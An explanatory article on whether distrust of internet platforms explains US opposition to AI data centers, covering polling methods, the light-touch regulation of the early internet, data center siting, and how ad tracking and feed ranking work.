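# Public trust in AI companies and what the growth of the internet suggests about resistance to AI data centers

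## What does it mean to call the internet a precedent for AI infrastructure?

An AI data center is a building full of computers that train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that develop or run the largest models need many of these buildings. Some of these companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are young, while Google, Amazon and Meta grew large on the commercial internet, and Microsoft did so earlier on software for personal computers. Opposition to new data centers rose sharply in the United States in 2025 and 2026, and commentators disagree about whether people object mainly to the buildings' effects on neighborhoods or to the companies behind them. Those who blame the companies often look to the history of the internet for an explanation.

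Around the year 2000, about 8 in 10 Americans expected the new millennium to bring a triumph of science and technology, and most thought well of computers and the internet, according to The McDowell News' *Rare Moment of Unity* (2026). They took up search engines, social networks and online shops, and kept using them while their opinion of the companies fell. Something similar seems to be happening with AI. In a July 2026 YouGov poll cited by the newspaper, most adults had recently used AI, yet fewer than 1 in 5 trusted technology companies to manage its development. These figures imply that at least three in ten adults had used AI but did not say they trusted the companies. Using and valuing a technology while distrusting the companies behind it is usually called ambivalence.

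For two decades, distrust of tech companies seldom stopped people from opening accounts with them, but many of the same people now oppose data centers. In *Data centers have exposed big tech's trust deficit* (Resilience, 2026), the essayist John Elijah argues that this distrust is much older than AI, and that data centers are the one place where these companies have to ask permission.

### The argument in four links

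Elijah's essay is one version of a wider argument that treats the internet as a precedent, meaning an earlier case similar enough to AI that its outcome tells us what to expect. Spelled out, the argument has four links:

1. The internet grew under light-touch regulation: governments left it mainly to market forces and general law, and wrote few rules for it.
2. That growth produced harms, and the harms made people distrust the platforms, the online services that connect large numbers of users, advertisers or sellers.
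3. The distrust passed to AI companies.
4. The distrust causes people to resist data centers.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. If the early internet faced more regulation than people remember, platforms could still have harmed their users and lost their trust, and the rest of the argument would hold. But there would be less support for the policy lesson people often draw from it, that early rules for AI companies would spare them the same hostility.

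Another problem with the claim that platforms earned their distrust is that Americans distrust many things. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a set of polling results for an advocacy group, reports that 64% of respondents believe America is rigged for the elite. If people have lost trust in institutions in general, technology companies might have lost it however they behaved. To blame the platforms, we would want evidence that they lost more trust than banks or newspapers did, and lost it around the time of their own scandals.

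Distrust of Facebook does not have to carry over to OpenAI. Some of it carries over automatically because Meta and Google are AI companies themselves, but people may distrust the newer firms for reasons unrelated to social media. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports how Americans expected AI to affect 13 areas of life. Seven were covered in a spring 2026 survey and the other six in a survey of 1,320 US citizens that June and July. Respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, followed by children's safety online. People were complaining about platforms on both counts long before chatbots, which fits the idea that AI companies inherited distrust of the internet. Jobs came third, and that fear is much more about AI itself.

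The same pollsters' results complicate the claim that distrust causes resistance. Opposition to a local data center rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, but the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed (42%, then 39%). Opposition also differed little by AI use, at 64% among nonusers and 60% among heavy users. Steady pessimism about AI cannot by itself explain rising opposition. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, though, because the pollsters asked about AI's effect on the country, not trust in the companies. Existing distrust could also lead to resistance only once a developer proposes a data center nearby, in which case opposition rose because the proposals changed. A better test is whether, among people facing similar proposals, those who distrust the companies more also resist more.

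The uncertainties compound. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance. Resistance to data centers could still be strong and lasting if the argument failed, but it would have other causes, and the internet would be a poor guide to it.

### What a data center needs that an app does not

Data centers housed the machinery of the internet and of cloud computing (renting computing power over a network) long before the current AI boom. The United States has more than 4,000 of them, with large clusters in Virginia, Texas and California, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). For years few people outside those clusters thought much about them, and in January 2026 a quarter of the adults Pew surveyed had still heard nothing about them. In Virginia,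 which has more experience of data centers than anywhere else, 69% of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new one in their community, though The Spokesman-Review reports that the figure had dropped steeply when pollsters repeated the question. The 2023 result is hard to reconcile with the precedent argument. If the distrust is as old as Elijah says, Virginians already had it when most voters there said they were comfortable with a new data center.

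Data centers have become larger. A 100-megawatt center, modest by current standards, can use as much electricity as 90,000 homes, according to researchers at Caltech. The Stratos Project, planned for Box Elder County in rural Utah, would put some 60 buildings on 40,000 acres and draw an estimated 9 gigawatts at full capacity, or as much as about 8 million homes at the Caltech rate. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* equates this to twice the electricity Utah now uses. Cooling the computers can also take a lot of water. The largest US technology companies have set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers, according to Fortune (2026).

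People can install an app without their town's approval, so a resident who distrusts its maker can decline to install it but cannot stop the neighbors from doing so. A data center needs land, a connection to the power grid and often a water supply, and in the United States counties and cities control most land use through zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. A developer whose project does not fit the existing zoning has to ask elected officials to change the rules or grant an exception, and the officials usually hold a public hearing before deciding. Residents who object can then together persuade them to refuse.

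Opponents of data centers do not always succeed. Box Elder's county commissioners approved the Stratos proposal although hundreds of locals opposed it, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). But voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers by ballot measure in June 2026, Spotlight PA (2026) reports.

Elijah's point that AI companies must ask permission to build a data center holds only where local law requires it. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has nearly 200 data centers, developers could for years build "by right", with no public hearing or county approval. Residents protested, and the county board ended the arrangement in March 2025 (Parker, 2026, *When the Cloud Hits the Ground*).

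What people lose by resisting probably matters as much as whether their permission is needed. Someone who quits a search engine or a social network loses something useful every day. A resident who blocks a data center loses no services, since a chatbot works equally well from a building two states away. The resident does give up a share of any jobs and tax revenue the project would have brought, but many people expect little of either. The same amount of distrust could therefore produce almost no boycotts of apps and a great deal of opposition to data centers. If so, that opposition is not evidence that people distrust AI companies more than they distrusted internet platforms.

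### How pollsters measure opinion

Most of the evidence on all four links comes from surveys, and surveys that seem to cover the same subject often measure different things. Trust is the expectation that a company will act competently and fairly when nobody can watch it. Pollsters usually ask about trust in a company to do a particular task, such as managing AI. Confidence is a broader judgment of an institution as a whole. The standard question asks people to rate many institutions on a scale from a great deal to very little, so technology companies can be compared with courts or churches. Favorability is whether someone's overall impression is good or bad. A customer may view Amazon favorably because it delivers parcels reliably, and still not trust it with a recording of their living room. A fall in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a fall in another, and it is safest to compare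 results only with earlier results from the same question.

Answers also depend on what the question names. "Big Tech" is an accusatory label modeled on "Big Tobacco" and invites people to think of power and scandal, while "Google" may only remind them of that morning's search. Naming a place has a similar effect. *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (YouGov, 2026) reports that only 51% call the construction of new data centers bad for the country. Part of that gap may come from the wording, since opposing construction is different from calling it bad. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) also reports more opposition to construction in people's own communities than in the country as a whole.

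The answer options also affect poll results. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (March 2026) found 71% opposed and barely a quarter in favor, with almost nobody in between. The Annenberg poll let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and a quarter did, leaving 61% opposed and 14% in support. A poll in partnership with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, found 46% opposed and 26% in support. Gallup found the most opposition overall, but Annenberg found the most among people who took a side: about four in five of them were opposed, against roughly three in four for Gallup and not quite two in three for ITIF. Effects like these tend to be larger when people know little about the subject, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) notes that few Americans claim to know a lot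 about data centers.

Polls also differ in how they find respondents. In a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from something close to a full list of the population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Many online polls instead use opt-in panels of people who signed up to take surveys, then adjust the results statistically to make the sample resemble the country. Some firms mix the two methods. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) uses a panel that the firm recruited partly through random addresses and random text messages and partly through online targeting.

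The margin of error covers only random sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3 points for 1,000 people split evenly. The formula gives 2.7 points for Annenberg's 1,320 respondents, but the center reports 3.5, as one would expect after weighting, which gives some people's answers more influence than others'. The margin for the difference between two such polls is roughly 5 points. The 12-point rise in opposition is well above that. The 3-point dip in pessimism about AI is within the margin, so it counts as no change. The Caltech researchers caution that the margin leaves out errors that arise when the people who join a panel or reply to a poll differ from those who do not. A larger sample does not reduce those errors. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy,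 2026) drew on 10,548 respondents, which reduces only the random sampling error, to about 1 point.

Even a flawless poll can show only that two opinions go together, for instance that people who distrust AI companies also oppose data centers. It cannot show which came first, or whether something else, such as a general dislike of big business, causes both. A randomized survey experiment can show cause and effect by giving randomly chosen groups different questions. The groups are alike on average in everything else, so if their answers differ by too much to be luck, the questions must be the cause.

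*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. The researchers asked 809 adults how they would feel about a facility within 10 miles of their home. Each person judged only one facility, either a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and rated the data center below the nuclear plant. In November 2025, researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute had instead asked the same 1,000 people about four kinds of project, including a data center and a car factory. Asking everyone about every project gives more precise comparisons, but it also lets people rank the projects against one another. The Virginia design prevents that, but its groups are small. With about 200 people in each, a gap between two facilities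 on a yes-or-no question has to reach about 10 percentage points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cole's team also asked how opportunistic the builder of each facility seemed, including whether it would break promises to get its way. This is close to a question about trust, and people rated data center developers the most opportunistic. But the researchers randomized the type of facility, not people's distrust of the builder. Distrust of the builder may lead people to dislike the building, or the reverse, and data centers also differ from warehouses in jobs, power use and many other ways. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that described the same building to everyone, with the same jobs and demand for water and power, and varied only the owner. One group might be told the owner was a well-known AI company, and another that it was a hospital network or a state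 university.

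## How unregulated was the growth of the internet?

The United States did regulate the internet as it grew, though people often call its growth unregulated. The argument that the internet is a precedent for AI relies on a weaker claim, that the internet grew with few rules. The federal government was lenient about what companies did with personal data and what their users posted. It was stricter about copyright and children, and strictest about telephone companies, whose lines most early users needed to get online.

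### Four decisions that favored private business

Until 1995 the core of the American internet was a public network. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research agency, sponsored its backbone, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks, and universities used it for free. NSF's acceptable use policy kept commercial traffic off the network, according to Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*. This policy was stricter than almost any rule the government later imposed on internet companies. NSF relaxed it as commercial providers appeared, and then decided to stop running a network.

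NSF took about three years to hand the internet backbone over to private carriers. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), a history by Merit, which had managed the backbone, describes a draft plan that NSF published for comment in 1992, a formal call for bids in May 1993 and awards early in 1994. Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore (acting for two regional phone companies) won the contracts for new network access points, where private networks could exchange traffic. NSF retired the old backbone in April 1995. It also subsidized the regional networks, which now had to buy their connections from private carriers. The subsidy fell from 100% in the first year to 75%, 50% and finally 25%, according to a 1995 NSF announcement.

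After that, any company could carry commercial traffic, and no agency set the prices that private backbones charged. But the government had picked the operators of the exchange points and paid for much of the transition, so it helped shape the new market. The internet was also growing rapidly before the handover. The backbone linked 217 networks in 1988 and more than 50,000 by the time it closed. CircleID (2015) credits the market with the growth from 16 million users in 1995 to about 3 billion twenty years later, but says nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Netscape had just released its first web browser, which would probably have increased traffic sharply anyway.

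The next decision came in February 1996, when Congress passed Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, as part of the Communications Decency Act. The larger telecommunications law that contained both also restricted the grounds on which local governments could refuse cell towers. Congress was reacting to a New York court ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy removed messages that broke its guidelines, and the court reasoned that this made it a publisher, legally responsible for a user's defamatory post. Another court had ruled that CompuServe, a rival that did not screen its message boards, was not liable. A service that screened its boards therefore faced more legal risk than one that did not. Representative Christopher Cox, who sponsored the section with Ron Wyden, called the Prodigy ruling "backward", according to the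 Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*.

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of something another person posted, or hold it liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. A federal appeals court read the first protection broadly in 1997. Kenneth Zeran had received many abusive calls after an anonymous America Online user posted his phone number in fake advertisements for T-shirts that made light of the Oklahoma City bombing. He sued after he complained to the company and more posts appeared. The court ruled against him, holding that Section 230 barred suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to withdraw a post, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains.

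Congress declared in the same section that it wanted the online market to remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law still applied. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. Cox (2020) describes the underlying principle as holding the creators of illegal content liable while sparing platforms that had no part in developing it.

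Much of the rest of the Communications Decency Act was an attempt to regulate. It made sending indecent material to minors online a crime, but the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997. Congress tried again in 1998, threatening commercial websites with fines of up to $50,000 and six months in prison for exposing minors to harmful material, and the courts blocked that law too. The light regulation of online content owed a good deal to the First Amendment, since Congress had wanted stricter rules.

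The White House gave the clearest statement of light-touch policy in July 1997, in its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Officials from 18 federal agencies had worked on it under Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Bill Clinton. Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). The Framework's first principle was that the private sector should lead, with industry regulating itself wherever appropriate. Under the Framework, governments should avoid new taxes, tariffs and "unnecessary regulations", and nobody should assume that the rules for telephones, radio and television suited the internet. Clinton directed federal agencies to be guided by these principles, in an order printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). The Framework did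 not bind Congress or the states and created no new legal rights.

It also asked for quite a lot of law. The administration wanted uniform rules for online contracts and stronger international copyright protection, which would give companies legal certainty, and it considered government action against fraud appropriate. It still controlled exports of strong encryption, the software that scrambles messages, though it had loosened those controls. On privacy, it preferred private efforts but warned that it would reconsider if they failed. Customers worried about their data would therefore have to rely largely on companies' promises.

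In October 1998, the Internet Tax Freedom Act banned new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, along with taxes that singled out online commerce or taxed the same sale twice. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The law is an early example of pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. It did not exempt online purchases from ordinary sales tax. Shoppers often avoided that tax because a 1992 Supreme Court decision stopped states from making sellers collect it unless the seller had a physical presence in the state. The Court overturned that decision in 2018.

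### Rules that companies did have to follow

Most internet users in the 1990s connected through a modem that dialed an ordinary phone number. Local phone companies were usually monopolies, and they could have charged internet providers heavily or kept the business for themselves, but federal regulators prevented this. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) separated basic phone service, which it regulated closely, from "enhanced" services that ran over phone lines, which it mostly left alone. In 1983 it exempted enhanced services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local phone companies.

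An internet provider could therefore rent business lines at the normal rate, and its customers could stay online for hours for the price of a local call. The FCC kept the exemption in 1997. Small providers with little more than a rack of modems could enter the market because the phone company had to serve them on regulated terms. The White House had warned against assuming that telephone rules suited the internet, but the internet then relied on those rules to grow.

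Copyright owners had much stronger rights against platforms than people like Zeran did, because Section 230 did not change intellectual property law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that hosts other people's files avoids paying damages for their infringements only if it meets certain conditions, such as removing a file promptly once the owner complains. A private person had no similar way to get a lie removed. Napster, a service for swapping music files, attracted tens of millions of users, but the record companies sued, and it shut down after a court order in 2001.

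The Federal Trade Commission (FTC 1998), which enforces consumer protection law, asked Congress for a law on data collected from children, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October. Websites must get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13 if the sites are aimed at them or the operators know a user is that young. When the rules took effect in 2000, the sites they covered were the only ones subject to mandatory federal privacy rules, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. Many companies responded by banning under-13s in their terms of service, which was cheaper than asking parents.

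The European Union took a different approach in its 1995 data protection directive, which covered nearly every business that handled personal data, online or off. A company needed a legal ground for using someone's data, such as consent or a contract, and had to let people see and correct what it held about them. Independent national authorities enforced the rules. The directive also prohibited sending personal data to countries without adequate protection, which worried the White House because American companies moved a great deal of it across the Atlantic. In 2000 the two sides agreed on an arrangement called Safe Harbor. American companies could promise to follow European-style principles and answer to the FTC if they broke the promise, so a company could owe its European customers protections that it did not owe its American ones.

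### The privacy law that Congress never passed

The FTC had given self-regulation several years to work. In 1998 it surveyed a random sample of commercial websites and found that 92% collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. It asked Congress for a law protecting children's privacy online but did not yet ask for broader privacy legislation. A 1999 survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found many more privacy policies, but only 10% of sites addressed all four of the standard principles: notice of what the company collects, choice about further uses, access to one's own data, and security. Most of the commissioners voted to give industry more time.

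The FTC changed its position the next year. For its report *Privacy Online* (2000), staff examined a random sample of 335 busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. Nearly all collected personal information. In the random sample, 88% of sites now posted some privacy disclosure, but only 20% of those that collected personal data met all four principles at least partly, compared with 42% of the most popular sites. About 8% of the random sample displayed a seal from a private program meant to enforce good practice. The staff judged sites by their written policies and did not check whether companies followed them.

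The commission voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress to require every consumer-oriented commercial site that collected personal information to follow the four principles, with an agency writing the detailed rules. The FTC could already sue a company for breaking its privacy promises, but it generally could not require a company to make any, so a company that made careful promises ran more legal risk than one that made none. Prodigy had faced a similar problem in 1995, when policing its message boards exposed it to lawsuits that a less careful service avoided. Congress fixed the problem for message boards within a year or so, but it never did the same for privacy.

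Swindle (2000), one of the two commissioners who voted against the request, told senators in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* that the report was "embarrassingly flawed" and that the majority had abandoned self-regulation without good reason. Most senators at the hearing still seemed interested in legislating, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

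The FTC dropped the request after President George W. Bush took office. Timothy Muris, who became FTC chairman in June 2001, announced that October that it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable law, as the FTC (2001) reported. Instead, he promised 50% more resources for privacy enforcement and a national do-not-call list. According to Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001), he considered privacy notices a wasteful way to protect people, thought offline data collection could be just as harmful, and did not want to impose new costs on an internet economy that was already slowing. Privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners replied that without a law, companies that already treated data fairly would be at a disadvantage, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*.

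The United States still has no general federal privacy law. Bipartisan bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers from California and other states did not want Congress to override stronger state laws, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026). By June 2026, 22 states had their own privacy laws. That month House Republicans held a hearing on a bill that would replace them with a single national standard. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes Republican Cliff Bentz wondering what online consent means when he scrolls past the policies and clicks "yes".

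His doubt also applies to the law the FTC wanted in 2000. Notice and choice protect people only if they read the notice and have a real alternative, and Muris was probably right that most would not read it. But the rights to see one's data and to have the company secure it do not depend on reading a notice. A law passed in 2001 would also have been in force before Facebook existed, when the companies that depended on personal data were smaller and had less money to fight it. It might not have prevented much of what followed, but it would at least have given the FTC something to enforce besides companies' own promises.

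### The case for leaving it alone

The case for light regulation was stronger than the later history of the platforms might suggest. The White House argued that the technology was changing so fast that rules were likely to be out of date by the time they took effect. Nobody yet knew which harms would be serious, so officials preferred to watch individual experiments, such as those in electronic payments, and step in later if necessary. They also expected unnecessary rules to raise prices and reduce the supply of online services. Starting an online business took little money, and compliance costs are hardest for companies with little money.

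Section 230 helped new companies in a similar way. A startup that let millions of strangers post could not have afforded to have a lawyer read every post or to defend a lawsuit over each one. If companies had been liable for their users' posts, many would probably have deleted anything risky or closed their message boards.

The internet's fast growth, the usual evidence for the defenders' view, is weaker evidence than it seems because several other things changed at once. Browsers made the web easy to use, computers got cheaper, and the FCC's rules kept dial-up affordable. The FTC also argued that the lack of privacy rules was holding growth back. It cited an estimate that privacy worries cost online retailers as much as $2.8 billion in 1999, when total online sales were between $20 billion and $33 billion. That would be about a tenth of the market, but such estimates rely heavily on what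 people tell pollsters, and people often worry about privacy and buy anyway.

Uncertainty about harms is a reason to delay rules, but critics of delay also have a reason to want rules early. While officials wait, companies build their businesses around whatever the law allows, and by the time the harms are clear they have money, customers and lobbyists to defend those businesses. Waiting is a reasonable policy only if someone eventually checks the results and acts on them. Its defenders seem to have the better argument on content, since without Section 230 platforms would probably have deleted many posts for fear of lawsuits. They have the weaker argument on privacy, because the FTC gave industry time, measured the results and judged that self-regulation had fallen short, and the government kept waiting.

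### What the public thought

In 2026, The McDowell News repeated the claim that 8 in 10 Americans around 2000 expected a triumph of science and technology. The claim merges two findings from Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role*, which reports a poll of 1,546 adults in spring 1999. About 8 in 10 said they felt hopeful about the coming of the year 2000. The pollsters used "triumph of science and technology" to summarize other answers, and they did not ask anyone about it in those words.

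The public was optimistic, though. In Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999), 89% said that science and technology would play a major role if life in the country improved, up from 77% in December 1996. Half the sample was asked about the internet among other recent changes, and 69% of them called it a change for the better, while 18% called it a change for the worse. Telemarketing, which also depended on companies having people's details, was much less popular, with 21% calling it a change for the better and 51% a change for the worse. Opinion was more divided on society's growing reliance on technology, which 55% considered good and 39% bad, and about a third considered the pace of technological change a major threat.

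Many of these people were judging something they had never used. Only 14% of adults went online in June 1995, according to a slightly different survey question, compared with 23% in July 1996 and 51% in the spring of 1999. People's good opinion of the internet at the end of the decade was therefore based partly on what they had heard about it.

Respondents to the 1999 poll thought less of companies than of technology, and only 52% expected multinational corporations to play a major role in improving life. Opinions of online companies were much harsher. In a survey cited in the FTC's 2000 report, 92% of people in online households said they did not trust online businesses with their personal data, and 82% agreed that there should be government rules on its use. Questions that ask people to agree with a statement tend to inflate the numbers, and the FTC was choosing evidence to support its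 request for a law. Even so, 92% is high enough to leave little doubt that most people online were uneasy about their data.

Distrust over personal data was already widespread in 2000, when Google was a small company and Facebook did not exist, so the platforms' later conduct did not create it. People liked the technology but doubted the companies behind it, and between a quarter and a half of internet users, depending on the survey, had bought something online anyway. What the platforms did later could have deepened the distrust or spread it from data to other matters.

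### How companies sited the first data centers

The buildings that housed the early internet attracted much less attention than the websites. One of the access points NSF had arranged was just outside Washington, and internet companies gathered nearby to exchange traffic cheaply, which is one reason so many data centers are in Northern Virginia. In the 1990s, many data centers occupied floors of ordinary office buildings or old telephone exchanges, where neighbors would notice little change.

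By the mid-2000s the largest companies wanted whole data center campuses, and they looked for cheap land and electricity in small towns. Google built its first in The Dalles, Oregon, near several hydroelectric dams on the Columbia River. Google negotiated through a subsidiary called Design LLC, and local officials signed confidentiality agreements and for a time would not say publicly which company was coming. Oregon law let the local governments exempt the new buildings from most property tax for 15 years. The next year Google chose Lenoir, North Carolina, a furniture town that had lost many of its factory jobs, after state and local governments offered tax breaks that could be worth more than $200 million over 30 years. Google expected to employ about 200 people there.

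Secrecy could last long after a data center opened. When The Oregonian newspaper asked The Dalles in 2021 how much water Google was using, the city went to court to keep the figure private, arguing that it was a trade secret. The city dropped the case in late 2022, and the records it released showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

Companies had ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy. A landowner who knows that the buyer is Google will ask for more money, and a rival may learn where the next campus is going. Officials competing for an employer also had reason to keep quiet until they had a deal. But secrecy let a company win a town government's consent before most residents knew about the project. Where the law let developers build by right, as in Loudoun County, there might be no hearing even after residents found out.

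Organized opposition seems to have been rare in those years, but the secrecy makes it hard to tell whether people trusted the companies more than they do now. Residents who learned the builder's name after the vote had no chance to show whether they trusted it. The early campuses were also much smaller than the ones AI companies now propose. Some of the present opposition may come simply from people hearing about the projects in time to object.

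## How did platforms capture attention and personal data, and why did people keep using them?

Google and Facebook each attracted millions of users before settling on advertising as a reliable way to make money. Users paid nothing, so revenue depended on how many ads people saw and how much advertisers paid for each one. People see more ads when they stay longer, and advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to respond. Both companies therefore had a financial reason to seek more of their users' time and data.

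### How a visit becomes an advertisement

Google and Facebook record what people search for, click on, watch and skip. The companies also track people on other websites. Many sites use free tools from Google or Meta, Facebook's parent company, to count visitors or check whether their ads work. When a page loads, the tool reads an identification number from a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, and sends it to Google or Meta with the page's address. A company with tools on thousands of sites can combine these reports into a browsing history.

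For *Online Tracking* (2016), the computer scientists Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan used an automated browser to visit a million websites. They found trackers from many companies, but only Google, Facebook, Twitter and one advertising firm had trackers on more than 10% of the sites. Phones have an advertising ID that works like a tracking cookie. If someone signs in to the same account on a phone and a laptop, the company that runs the account can combine the two records.

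Companies gradually began linking people's browsing histories to their names. In 1999 DoubleClick, which placed ads on other companies' websites, bought a firm with records of catalog purchases, and it planned to attach names to people's browsing histories. It gave up the plan the next year after protests and an FTC inquiry. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008, and in 2016 it changed its privacy policy so that it could combine DoubleClick's browsing records with the names in Google accounts. Google asked existing users to agree and made this the default for new users.

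The platform uses these records to estimate the chance that a person will click on a particular ad, by comparing that person's history with those of millions of others. The advertiser does not have to learn who the person is. Meta's lawyers argued that the company does not sell user data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). That argument fits this model, in which Meta keeps the data and sells access to the people it describes.

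Personal data spreads further on the wider web. When a page with advertising space loads, an exchange sends details of the visitor, often including the device and a rough location, to many advertising firms, which have about a tenth of a second to bid for the space. The losing bidders receive the details too. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against this system, estimated in 2022 that exchanges broadcast the average American's online activity or location 747 times a day.

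### One auction, with numbers

Suppose a woman opens a social network that has room for one ad, and three advertisers, two of them shoe shops, each offer a price per click. The platform multiplies each offer by the chance that she will click, which gives the expected value of showing her that ad once. If it has no data about her, it uses average click rates. If it has a record that she looked at running shoes on a shop's website yesterday, it might double its estimate of the chance of a click for both shoe shops.

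| Advertiser | Offer per click | Chance of a click, no data | Value of one showing | Chance of a click, with data | Value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop A | $2.00 | 1% | 2.0 cents | 2% | 4.0 cents |
| Shoe shop B | $1.50 | 1% | 1.5 cents | 2% | 3.0 cents |
| Bank | $4.00 | 0.2% | 0.8 cents | 0.2% | 0.8 cents |

Shop A wins with or without the data. In a common type of auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, which here is $1.50 per click. With the data, the clicks come twice as often, so the platform earns 3 cents on average instead of 1.5 cents. Real auctions are more complicated because platforms also score the quality of each ad, and many exchanges now charge winners their full bid.

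If the woman sees 20 ads in half an hour, the platform earns 30 cents without the data and 60 cents with it, because the data doubles her click rate. If she stays for an hour and sees 40 ads, it earns 60 cents without the data and $1.20 with it, so doubling both her time and her click rate quadruples the revenue. These sums are roughly realistic, since Facebook took in about $227 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023, or about 60 cents a day.

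If shop B dropped out, the data would be worth nothing to the platform, because shop A would have to outbid only the bank and would pay 0.8 cents whether or not the platform knew about the shoes. Personal data raises revenue when several advertisers want to reach the same person, so it is worth most to a platform that already has millions of advertisers.

Researchers disagree about how much tracking adds to publishers' advertising revenue. In 2019 Google turned off cookies for a random sample of visitors to 500 large publishers' sites, and the publishers' advertising revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. The same year the economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied the sites of one large media company and found that a cookie raised revenue per ad by only about 4%. The loss in Google's experiment is probably larger than publishers would see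 if tracking ended for everyone, because advertisers could move their money to visitors they could still track.

In 2021, Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, which was more than 8% of its 2021 revenue of about $118 billion.

### How ranking holds attention

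Platforms can show more ads the longer people stay, so they design their services to hold people for as long as possible, a practice known as attention capture. Feeds have no end, videos start by themselves, and notifications prompt people to return. The ranking of posts probably matters most. The software predicts how likely a user is to click, comment on, share or keep watching each available post, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

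The company decides what earns a high score. Until 2012, YouTube favored videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. It then began to favor videos that people watched for longer. Facebook changed its formula in 2018, and The Wall Street Journal later published the details from internal documents. A like earned one point, an emotional reaction or plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, said he wanted people to interact more with friends and expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Employees warned that the formula favored angry posts, which attract a lot of comments.

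Two experiments tested how ranked feeds affect users. During the 2020 election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Over three months, these users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the ranked feed, but the researchers found no clear change in their political attitudes. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed about 800 Twitter users posts from their own ranked feeds alongside the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The ranked feed contained more posts that were hostile to political opponents, and people did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking seems to hold people's attention, partly with posts they would not choose if asked, but its harm to politics is much less clear.

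### What happened when people left Facebook

Surveys show that heavy users of social media are often less happy, but this may be because unhappy people use it more. Economists have therefore paid people to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Among those who asked for less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate.

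The people who left gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarized. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The researchers estimated that this was 25% to 40% of the typical effect of psychological interventions such as therapy.

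Allcott and a larger team, working with Meta, repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Some stayed off the platform for six weeks, and the comparison group stayed off for only one. Staying off longer improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The Instagram effect came mostly from women under 25.

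These benefits are small, and they may overstate or understate the harm. Participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. Both studies also took place just before national elections, when Facebook may have been unusually unpleasant. But participants missed out because their friends stayed, so the benefit might be larger if a whole social circle left together.

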